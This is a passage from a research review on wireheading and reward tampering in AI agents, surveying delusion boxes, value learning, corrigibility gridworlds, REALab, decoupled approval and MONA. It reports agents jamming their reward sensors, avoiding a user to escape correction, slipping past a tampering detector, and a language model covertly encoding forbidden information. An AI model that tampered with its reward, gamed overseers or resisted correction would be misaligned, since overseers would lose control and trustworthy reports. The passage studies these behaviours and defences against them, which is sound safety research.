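Making an agent short-sighted would therefore protect it from this box, but would also stop it from doing useful jobs whose rewards come late. Aslanides shows this drawback in a simulation where an agent chooses between 4 points at every step and 1,000 points every six steps. An agent with full knowledge of the environment chose the 1,000 points if it looked at least six steps ahead, and chose worse otherwise.

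The AIXIjs simulations run simplified versions of AIXI, which plan by sampling possible futures instead of calculating all of them. They introduced the blue tile that Majha and colleagues later used to replace an agent's reward signal. Aslanides's agent looked for the ordinary reward dispenser until the blue tile was within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

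Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation. With five possible moves at each step, there are 15,625 sequences of six moves and about 244 million sequences of twelve. Aslanides's agents normally sampled 600 possible futures. With very few samples, even an agent that knew the whole grid could not find the ordinary dispenser.

The demonstration illustrates Ring and Orseau's argument well but tests it only weakly. Aslanides says that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for a reward-seeking agent, so a competent planner would choose the blue tile once it came into range. The simulations also have unexplained results. In one experiment, agents that sought improbable observations earned more reward than the agent built to seek reward, and Aslanides could not find out why.

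### Agents that can reach some of their own parts

In a 2019 analysis, Majha and colleagues used the same software to study "partially embedded" agents. These agents still have a boundary between themselves and the world, but their actions can affect some of their own parts. The researchers drew diagrams of cause and effect inside the agent. An agent has a reason to tamper with a part only if changing it can change the reward, so the opportunities for tampering depend on how the designers calculate reward.

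| What the reward depends on | What the agent has a reason to change |
|---|---|
| The true state of the world | The reward signal or the reward function |
| The agent's observations | Also its observations, or the process that produces them |
| The agent's beliefs | Also its beliefs, or the routine that updates them |

No real robot can earn reward directly for the true state of the world, because it has to calculate its reward from what it can observe.

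Majha and colleagues made versions of the blue tile that changed the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the process that produces observations, and their agents used all four. They did not simulate belief tampering, so their analysis of it rests on the diagram. The agents knew the map from the start, except for the dispenser's location, so the experiments show what a planner does with a tampering opportunity it already knows about. They do not test whether a learner would discover one.

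The paper also proposes defining an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if it behaves differently from an otherwise similar agent that has no access to its own parts. This definition works for many kinds of agent because it refers to behaviour and not to how an agent represents reward. But it is too broad, as Majha and colleagues partly concede, because an agent might change its observation process to see better. A robot that wiped dust off its lens would count as vulnerable, just like one that covered the lens.

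### Finding the box

Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have already explored enough to be sufficiently sure that the box exists. This is a large assumption even for AIXI. Aslanides describes a 2010 theorem by Orseau showing that in some environments AIXI eventually settles for a suboptimal policy, because it expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain. It could therefore miss a delusion box that it would use if it knew about it.

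An agent's starting assumptions can also keep it away from a delusion box. In another AIXIjs simulation, an agent began with a strong but false belief that the squares next to it were traps. It expected to lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but only 1 point a step by waiting, so it stayed in the corner for the whole simulation. A designer could try to make an agent equally wary of a delusion box, but the belief would have to be specific to the box, because the agent in the corner never found any ordinary reward.

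Learners that don't plan have to reach the box by accident. Suppose the robot that needs three particular moves to get there makes a random move 5% of the time, choosing equally among five moves. If its normal policy never takes it towards the box, the chance of making the right three moves in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A household robot might never do it, but a simulated robot that makes a billion attempts during training would do it about a thousand times. Each time, the reward could strengthen the habit of going there.

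A planner might not need to find the box by accident, because it could infer from knowledge of its own hardware that one was possible. Orseau told MIRI that the usual separation between agent and environment is quite safe to use if we assume that the agent's brain can't be broken or affected by drugs or other outside influences, but doubted that this would hold for advanced artificial agents, because source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain. The results about ideal agents therefore apply best to systems that plan well ahead and know how their own reward reaches them. A weaker learner may keep doing its job only because it has never found the box.

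## Goals about the world in place of a reward signal

Three of Ring and Orseau's ideal agents use a delusion box because they care only about the rewards or observations they receive. Several researchers have proposed giving agents goals about the world instead. Such an agent has a utility function that ranks states of the world, and it uses its present utility function to judge every future it could bring about, including futures in which its utility function or sensors have changed. Supporters argue that this agent would regard wireheading as a failure and avoid it.

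### A chess machine with a win counter

In 2008 Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. The machine counts its wins in memory, and it could raise the count without playing. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro argues that it won't do this if its model correctly represents chess games and winning, because it will predict that spending its time raising the count would win it no more games.

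Suppose the machine has time for 100 games and a 50% chance of winning each one. It could use the same time to raise its counter from zero to a million.

| Plan | Value if the goal is to win games | Value if the goal is a high counter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Play 100 games | 50 | 50 |
| Raise the counter to a million | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Equally clever machines will choose opposite plans depending on whether their goal is about the world or a reward signal. Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk* that the danger of wireheading "depends very critically on exactly how you formulate your utility function."

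In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) applies the same reasoning to changes in the utility function itself. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would start working against what it had valued. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even though it would be content afterwards. Omohundro concludes that almost all systems will protect both their utility functions and the systems that measure utility.

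Tomasik (2014), in an essay on how common wireheading is likely to be, attributes the difference roughly to whether an agent evaluates an action with the utility function it had before the action or the one it has after. Tomasik's example is a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine that makes people believe that they, their families and the world are perfectly happy. Suppose a parent's utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children, and all three are at 6 out of 10. The total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. In the machine, the parent's happiness rises to 10 but each neglected child's falls to 1, so the true total is 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, though the parent would believe it was 20. A parent who evaluated the machine before entering, with accurate beliefs, would therefore reject it.

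### Utility from a history or a model

Daniel Dewey's 2011 version, the observation-utility maximiser, has no reward signal and instead calculates utility from its history of actions and observations. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Dewey argues that the agent would not rewrite its utility function or its memories, because it would evaluate either change using its current utility function. Tampering with sensors is harder to rule out. Dewey answers that the tampering would leave evidence in the history, and a properly designed utility function would then treat the sensor readings as unreliable.

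For a robot vacuum, "closed the flap, saw no dirt" should therefore score lower than "looked at the floor, saw no dirt". But the designer has to write a utility function that can distinguish the two, and the utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent could not. A designer who tried to list every suspicious history would probably miss some.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposes applying the agent's utility function to its own estimate of the state of the world. The agent learns a model from its actions and observations, then uses it to estimate that state, including parts it can't currently see. A robot vacuum would learn that moving the flap changes the picture but not the floor, so after closing the flap it would still estimate that the floor was dirty. The designers would describe dirt and floors in terms that match objects in the model once the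 robot has learned it.

Hibbard gives examples of agents that do not delude themselves, and compares them with a person who avoids methamphetamine because they foresee that it would stop them caring about their health and family. The drawback, which Hibbard admits in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, is that the utility function has no simple mathematical expression.

Dewey also proposed agents that learn their utility function. Such an agent starts with a large pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how likely each one is, given the history. It values an action by averaging over both possible futures and possible utility functions:

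value of an action = Σ P(history | action) × Σ P(U | history) × U(history)

The first sum covers every history that could follow the action, and the second covers every utility function U in the pool. The problem is that the agent's actions affect the history, and the history determines which utility function looks right.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates Dewey's agent with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose the drone assigns an 80% probability to the owner wanting it at work and 20% to home. The workplace is far away, so a correct delivery there is worth 6, while a correct delivery at home is worth 10. A delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing. If the drone reads a message from the owner and obeys it, the expected value is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. But suppose the drone can overwrite the message with the word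 "home". If its updating rule treats the new message as the owner's, the drone will become certain that the owner wants the sandwich at home, and it will value this plan at 10. If the rule ignores messages that the drone wrote itself, a trip home is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2. So learning the utility function doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with evidence unless the updating rule takes tampering into account.

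### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to prevent this trick without requiring designers to foresee each form of tampering. They kept the reward signal, which is convenient for the people in charge, but used it as evidence about what those people want.

In their set-up, a judge looks at the state of the world, s, and gives it a score based on the true utility function, u*. They call this score the inner reward. The agent never sees it directly. It sees the observed reward, which has passed through a self-delusion function, d, that stands for whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor:

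inner reward = u*(s)

observed reward = d(inner reward)

d does not change the score if the sensor is intact, but it changes every score to 1 if the agent has jammed the sensor at 1.

In the worked example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first assigns −1 to a loss, and the agent correctly believes it has a 2/3 chance of being the true one. The second assigns +1 to a loss and has a 1/3 chance.

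Without any constraint, the agent deliberately loses and jams its sensor at 1. Only the second utility function gives a loss a score of 1, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained learner values every action just as a reward-seeking agent does. Once it has observed a reward, the only utility functions it still considers possible are those that give the current state exactly that score, so it values the state at the observed reward.

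Under the constraint, the agent may take an action only if two predictions of the reward, B and C, agree in every state that could result. B comes from the agent's model of what it will observe, including the effects of a jammed sensor. C comes only from how likely the agent thinks each utility function is.

If the agent loses with the sensor jammed at 1, B gives a 100% chance of a reward of 1 and C gives 1/3. Because these differ, the agent may not do it. If the agent loses honestly, B and C match, since both give a 1/3 chance of +1 and a 2/3 chance of −1. The agent may do this, but the expected reward is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

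When B and C agree, the agent can't expect an action to shift its opinion about the true utility function in any particular direction. It can still learn from the reward it then receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They adapted the principle from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, who studied agents that might manipulate the process by which they acquire new values. Under the constraint, the value of an action a becomes

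V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum covers the possible states s and utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The constraint allows some tampering. The chess agent could jam its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because both utility functions predict a 0 there. But it would have no incentive to do so, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't tamper without an incentive, since tampering usually takes effort.

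They also ran a small simulation with five states of the world, four states of the sensor and ten possible utility functions. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the sensor jammed at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent took only permitted actions, which left the sensor intact under most settings. The simulation checks the mathematics more than it tests a realistic agent. Both the proof and the simulation cover a single action followed by a single reward, and the simulated agents could simply choose which state to enter.

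The proof also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest putting the agent in a few situations where the designers know nothing has interfered with the reward, then calculating C from the agent's predictions in them. Two well-chosen situations were enough for their ten utility functions. Nobody knows how many situations an agent would need if it considered every goal a person might have, or how much damage a slight mismatch between B and C would do.

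### Would a rational agent refuse to wirehead?

The argument that a rational agent will refuse to wirehead is sound if the agent has an accurate model of the world, a goal about things in that model, and a utility function that stays fixed. Intelligence can give the agent an accurate model, but not the other two. AIXI plans perfectly, but its goal is to maximize its reward signal, so its intelligence makes it better at wireheading.

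Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents without one will have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair point about badly wrong models, but an agent could know a great deal about pistols and hair dryers and little about its own code, because it handles objects every day and rarely edits itself. It may also learn from an accident with an object, but after accidentally changing its own goal, it may no longer see anything to correct.

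Omohundro gives three exceptions to the claim that an agent will keep its utility function fixed. An agent could have a utility function that rewards changing it, though designers are unlikely to want one. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage if it expected never to need that part. Or it might give itself a real desire for revenge and show its rivals that desire so that they believe its threats.

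A fixed goal is also a drawback if the designers chose the wrong one. Omohundro argues that the chess machine would resist being switched off, since it would then win no more games. It would resist having its goal corrected for much the same reason. Everitt and Hutter point out that even a learning agent could have this problem. If it always pursued its current best guess at the true utility function, it would have a reason to stop learning, so that its future selves kept pursuing the same guess. Their agent avoids this by valuing outcomes according to what it will believe after seeing the reward.

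### One mistake in a hundred

Yampolskiy quantifies the objection that real agents sometimes mispredict the effects of changing themselves. If an agent is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred of its decisions about self-modification will be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, so it would "go astray as soon as it is turned on."

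The calculation treats every decision as a decision about self-modification, but a machine could make trillions of choices about chess moves and very few about its own goals. It also treats every mistake as dangerous, when some would just be turning down a harmless improvement. Finally, it assumes a constant 1% error rate, although a cautious agent could refuse any change whose effects it found hard to predict.

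The objection is weaker under more modest assumptions, but it still holds. If each change independently has a 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the risk is about 10% after ten changes and 63% after a hundred. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only postpones the problem, since the risk reaches 63% after a million changes. An agent that expects to rewrite itself indefinitely would have to keep lowering its error rate, or remain able and willing to undo its mistakes.

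Everitt and others had shown that the ability to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents that fall slightly short of this and examines which kinds of imperfection get worse over time.

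Their worst case is an agent that sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best. Let ε be the largest shortfall it allows, γ its discount factor, and 1 the most utility it can get per step. After t steps of possible self-modification, the largest loss is the smaller of these two amounts:

ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most utility the agent can get is 10. Its possible loss starts at 0.01, reaches about 1 at step 45, and is the full 10 by step 67. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts future utility. A change that will reduce utility by 1 in 44 steps' time counts as a loss of only about 0.01 today, so the agent may allow it and then lose the full 1 when that time comes.

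An agent that always chooses the best action according to slightly wrong beliefs does not deteriorate like this. With an error of 0.01 in its beliefs about the environment and the same discount factor, its loss is at most about 1.65 out of 10, however long it runs. It makes mistakes, but it never accepts a change that looks harmful given its nearly correct beliefs.

This model doesn't address Yampolskiy's worry that an agent may mispredict what a modification to itself will do. Its agents have perfect control over how they modify themselves, and their false beliefs are about the environment. A popular argument for goal preservation is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yampolskiy replies that in real life nobody would have told Gandhi what was in the pill. The results of Tětek and colleagues are also worst cases, for agents that can change anything about themselves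 at any time and that no human corrects. They show that a small error can grow into a complete loss, but not how often it would.

### When the goal no longer fits the model

A goal about things in an agent's model of the world can lose its meaning when the model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to its old concept of an atom. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is the agent's account of what the world consists of). AIXI never has one because its goal refers only to its own inputs, which keep the same format whatever it believes, but this also makes it vulnerable to wireheading.

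De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's and applying the old utility function to the result. With a good translation, the agent can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of a move there and translate back. The answer should be nearly the same as if the agent had made the prediction in the model it started from.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent could move left or right, and could detect only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal was to stand at the right end. Its first model of the corridor had four positions, and its corrected model had five. Starting from ten random points, a program searched for good translations between the two models. The best one matched the new right end with the old one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end.

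De Blanc's method matched the new middle position about half with each of the two old inner positions. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would be worth 1 and the new middle about 0.5, although the agent had never wanted to be halfway there. A goal is easiest to translate if the agent can identify it by something it observes. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

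Yampolskiy adds that a clever agent might deliberately change its ontology to disable part of its reward mechanism. An agent that judges changes by its present goal would have no motive to do this. During a real ontological crisis, though, the agent must translate that goal into the terms of its new model before it can apply it, so judging by the present goal gives little help in choosing the translation.

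### Writing the goal down, or learning it

Winning at chess is an unusually easy goal to write down. Everitt and Hutter point out that a designer may have a goal as vague as making people happy, and must express it in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network, the designer may not know which part of it stands for a person. Tomasik notes that even distinguishing humans from inanimate matter takes many common-sense principles.

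A clearly written goal can still be the wrong one. In Yampolskiy's example, an order to make all people happy is trivially satisfied if there are no people. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) cites a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. That future contains plenty of happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. An agent could bring about either future without wireheading.

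If an agent learns its goal, its designers don't have to write the goal down, but they still have to decide what counts as evidence for it. Sotala writes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that there is no satisfactory definition of human values for a learner to aim at. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 model avoids the question by assuming that the judge sees the true state of the world and scores it correctly, but a real judge can be mistaken. If a robot vacuum hides dirt under a rug and its owner praises the clean floor, the robot may learn that hidden dirt is fine. The constraint on its actions won't help, because the sensor is intact and the reward matches the owner's judgement.

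A learner could also arrive at a goal that reintroduces wireheading. The reward sensor is part of the world, so "the sensor shows a high number" is a goal about the world. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent with this goal would jam its sensor. The goal fits every reward the agent could receive, real or fake, so no amount of reward data can rule it out. They suggest that the agent might initially give this goal too little probability for it to matter, and that designers could consider only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor. The first suggestion is doubtful if the agent favours simple goals, since a high number on a sensor is much simpler to describe than a happy person. The second requires the designers to know which parts of the agent's model represent the sensor.

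### How likely wireheading is

Tomasik thinks wireheading may be fairly uncommon. Simple learners mostly don't know how to do it, and those that stumble into it, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever, would generally get stuck and accomplish little. More sophisticated agents, with goals about the world, could work out how to wirehead but would see that it defeated their goals. They might still do it by accident, through a bad change to their beliefs or code. To prevent this, Tomasik would stop an agent's actions from altering its beliefs and utility function, though an agent that improves itself must eventually change both.

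Tomasik calls the argument speculative and mentions having heard of actual AI systems that wireheaded. The argument also leaves out a possible third group, agents that are clever enough to find their reward channel and still have reward as their goal. Tomasik even describes a wireheading agent as a program that reasons its way to faking its reward. How common such agents are depends on what goals training produces, and reasoning about agents that already have goals can't settle that.

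Humans are an awkward test case, because they have detailed models of the world and some of them take drugs anyway. Tomasik's explanation is that people can stumble on drugs that imitate natural rewards, but they can't change their beliefs at will, so rewards based on belief are harder to fake. Yampolskiy thinks that people wirehead because they have no explicit utility function, and that those with a cause they would never give up are nearly immune. If he is right, the chess machine is less likely to wirehead than most people are, as long as its designers really did give it the goal of winning games.

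## Rocks and diamonds: an agent that can change its own reward function

A chess machine that protects its goal from change is useful only if its designers gave it the right goal. Designers often make mistakes, so they need agents that don't change their own reward functions but still let people correct them. Everitt and colleagues study this problem in a small gridworld where an agent can change its own reward function and a user can correct it.

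### The gridworld

The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid by walking into them. The intended task is to gather diamonds in a goal area. At every step, the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings d and r can each be +1 or −1. Each has its own tile on the grid, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. When the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets d to +1 and r to −1, the values the designers intended. Both settings start at the opposite values, so at first the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

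Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps and the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The agent needs five steps to bring in each object and four to visit a settings tile. The user stands on the direct route to the objects, and walking around the user takes one extra step. The timings are invented, but the rules are the gridworld's.

| Route | Reward the agent receives | Score under the starting settings | Score under the intended settings |
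|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk past the user, then bring in the diamond | 25 | −25 | 25 |
| Walk round the user, then bring in both rocks | 43 | 43 | −43 |
| Walk round the user, bring in both rocks, flip d, then bring in the diamond | 53 | 33 | −33 |

On the first route, the diamond arrives at step 5 and gives the agent a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 25 steps. On the second, the rocks arrive at steps 6 and 11, so they give rewards totaling 24 and 19. The third route adds a diamond at step 20, which gives another 10 because the agent has flipped d.

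A standard agent maximises the reward it receives, so it prefers the third route to the other two. An optimal standard agent in the original gridworld also sets both d and r to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues count both walking round the user and flipping a setting as reward-function tampering, because the designers were relying on the agent not to do either.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

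In a causal diagram, an arrow from one event to another means that the first can affect the second. In a farm example from *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), the time of year affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both of these affect how slippery the pavement is. A change can affect only what can be reached by following the arrows forwards. Turning on the sprinkler by hand can make the pavement slippery, but it can't change the rain, even though rain and sprinkler use both vary with the season.

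A causal influence diagram adds an agent. Square boxes stand for its decisions, diamond-shaped boxes for its rewards and circles for everything else, including chance events. Solid arrows show causes. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. In the gridworld, an action can lead to reward in two ways:

action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

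action → settings → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first path. The second path means the agent may have an incentive to tamper, because an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a forward path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. If the settings already gave the maximum reward in every situation, the agent would gain nothing by changing them, even though the diagram would still contain the path. A missing path does rule out the incentive, as long as the diagram is accurate, so designers can try to build agents whose diagrams lack the tampering path.

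### Planning with the present reward function

One way to remove the path is to have the agent score every future it considers with its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are hypothetical programs that can rewrite any of their own code. An agent planning at step k would change what it maximises as follows:

standard agent: Σₜ R(sₜ, θₜ)

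agent using its present function: Σₜ R(sₜ, θₖ)

Here sₜ is the state of the grid at a future step t, θₜ is the settings at that step, and θₖ is the settings now. The second agent gains nothing by flipping d, because it still counts a future diamond as −1. Under the starting settings, the third route in the table scores 33 and the second scores 43.

The user may still change the settings later, and the agent will then plan with the new ones. It might spend several steps bringing in rocks and then have to take them out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle such changes, with opposite effects on correction.

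An agent can take later changes into account. It predicts that if it meets the user, it will start gathering diamonds, which its present function scores at −25. It therefore walks round the user and gathers rocks. Its diagram contains a longer path:

action → later settings → later action → positions → reward under the present settings

This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, and here the agent preserves a mistake. The same behaviour would be useful if the settings were correct, because the agent would protect them from accidental changes.

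An agent can instead plan as though its present settings will never change. It expects a reward of 45 from walking straight to the rocks and 43 from going round the user, so it walks straight ahead. The user corrects the settings, and the agent brings in the diamond. The agent had no reason to avoid the user or to seek correction, so if the user stood in a distant corner, it would go on gathering rocks.

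*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which is about constructing goals that accept updates, defines corrigibility in a way that separates these two agents. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through the designated channel were guaranteed not to change its goal. The agent that anticipates changes fails this test because it takes a detour around a user whose corrections work, but would walk straight past if they had no effect.

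Ignoring changes to its reward function removes an agent's incentive to tamper with it only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own settings. For an agent that anticipates changes, the settings must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter them to learn from the user's reaction.

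### Agents that learn from the user

An agent can also treat the user's actions as evidence about the intended reward function, much as in value reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues call one version of this direct learning. In the gridworld, if such an agent knows that the user's update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

This agent seeks information, which is usually helpful, but it might use force to get it from the user. It also depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects the intended task. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

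Another version uses the settings that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that d would have become +1 and r would have become −1, and it can maximise that reward function without making the visit. Tampering with the real settings doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

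| Agent | What it does in the gridworld | How it treats correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets d and r to +1 and gathers everything | Resists it if that brings more reward |
| Present function, anticipating changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists it |
| Present function, ignoring changes | Walks past the user and gathers diamonds | Neither resists nor seeks it |
| Direct learning | Visits the user and gathers diamonds | Seeks it, but may dismiss it as uninformative |
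| Settings under a safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds | May ignore corrections that the safe policy would not have led to |

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining learning with indifference to changes in the learning process. The agent could then prepare for several possible goals, and the user could still switch off the learning if it went wrong.

### Basing reward on beliefs

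Planning with a fixed reward function doesn't prevent reward-input tampering. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward function uses that same view. Certain tiles add a fake diamond or rock that stays in the view as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

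In principle, a reward function that depends on the full history of actions and observations could prevent this by rewarding only one exact sequence of moves. In this grid, the agent would have to go up one step, then right, then stop. But a designer who already knew the right moves could program them directly.

Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's model of the world is more practical, because a fake diamond earns nothing if the agent knows it is fake. In the gridworld, the agent's view is clear at the start, and trying to add a fifth fake object removes all the fakes. The agent therefore has a good reason to keep track of the real diamonds, since a model that includes their locations will better predict what the agent could see later.

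Majha and colleagues warned that an agent rewarded for its beliefs might tamper with those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues respond by having the agent judge its plans with its present predictive model as well as its present reward function. This creates another problem when engineers retrain the model. Suppose the model is 90% confident that a diamond is in the goal area and represents this as (0.9, 0.1), while the retrained version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would now reward the opposite outcome.

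As before, an agent may try to prevent the retraining if it anticipates this change, but has no incentive to do so if it ignores the change. Even then, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task. If the robot vacuum could never observe any difference between a clean floor and a dirty one, its beliefs couldn't reflect that difference.

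### REALab: storing the reward in movable blocks

Most simulators send reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they can't show whether the agent would tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection. It is a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks represents the reward. The program sets the reward by moving one block, and the agent reads it from the blocks' positions. An agent that pushes or carries the blocks changes its own reward. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

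In one task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples, stand on a sensor to open the door, and then take the large one. The simulator keeps the true score separately, so experimenters can compare it with what the agent read from the blocks.

An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Another agent received advice at each step on how good an action would be in the long run, and tried only to maximise the advice for that step. It mostly gathered apples, but grabbed the blocks when its route took it next to them.

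### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to stop even this opportunistic tampering. A supervisor gives an approval score for an action, considering its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent uses its policy to choose an action to take and, independently, an action to ask about. It learns only from the score for the action it asked about.

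Suppose an agent can pick an apple, which the supervisor scores at 1, or move a block, which the supervisor scores at 0. Moving the block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. If the agent always asks for the score of the action it takes, it reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to move the block.

Now suppose the agent chooses its action and its question separately, and moves the block half the time. The score is then 5 points too high on average, whichever action it asks about. It reads an average of 6 for the apple and 5 for the block. The apple's lead stays at 1 however often the agent moves the block, because the false points don't depend on the question.

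Uesato and colleagues prove this result for tampering that adds the same amount to every score in a given situation. The result can fail if tampering raises the scores for some questions more than others. If moving the block added 10 points only when the agent asked about moving the block, that action would average 5 points and the apple only 1. The researchers admit that their assumption of equal additions is too strong for many real settings.

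The researchers tested the method on the apple task. An episode counted as tampering if the number written to the blocks and the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and results were averaged over two training runs per method. The researchers tried both Q-learning algorithms, which estimate how good each action is, and policy-gradient algorithms, which directly adjust the probability of choosing each action.

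| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

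The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure. But much of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval itself, and a smaller part from decoupling. The approval scores also gave the agents a lot of help, because they came from a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor might find it much harder to judge actions that the agent never takes.

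The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering, and it caught every case in tests on a standard agent it had not seen before. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

### Making the agent short-sighted

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, also uses an overseer's judgement of long-term consequences. It trains an agent to maximise only the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from an action to rewards at later steps, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would bring it reward later. The agent can still have an incentive to fool the overseer about its current action.

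The Camera Dropbox gridworld has two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want one box in the hole. Pushing a box in earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera's view with one box, then pushes both boxes into the hole and scores twice. The short-sighted agent doesn't learn this, because blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and the overseer doesn't recommend it.

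The overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good without using its actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval does depend on results. Their agent was a language model that summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. They based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary. Reward hacking returned, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which improved the frozen model's decisions.

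In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined how good the overseer needs to be. In the original experiment's published data, an ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never did and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most had not learned to do much.

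### When training rewards the tampering

Everitt and colleagues' planning results assume that designers can decide what the agent maximises. In much of reinforcement learning, designers choose only the algorithm that shapes the policy. If an agent flips d by accident and then earns extra reward for a diamond, training will reinforce the flip, even though a planner using the old settings would assign it no benefit.

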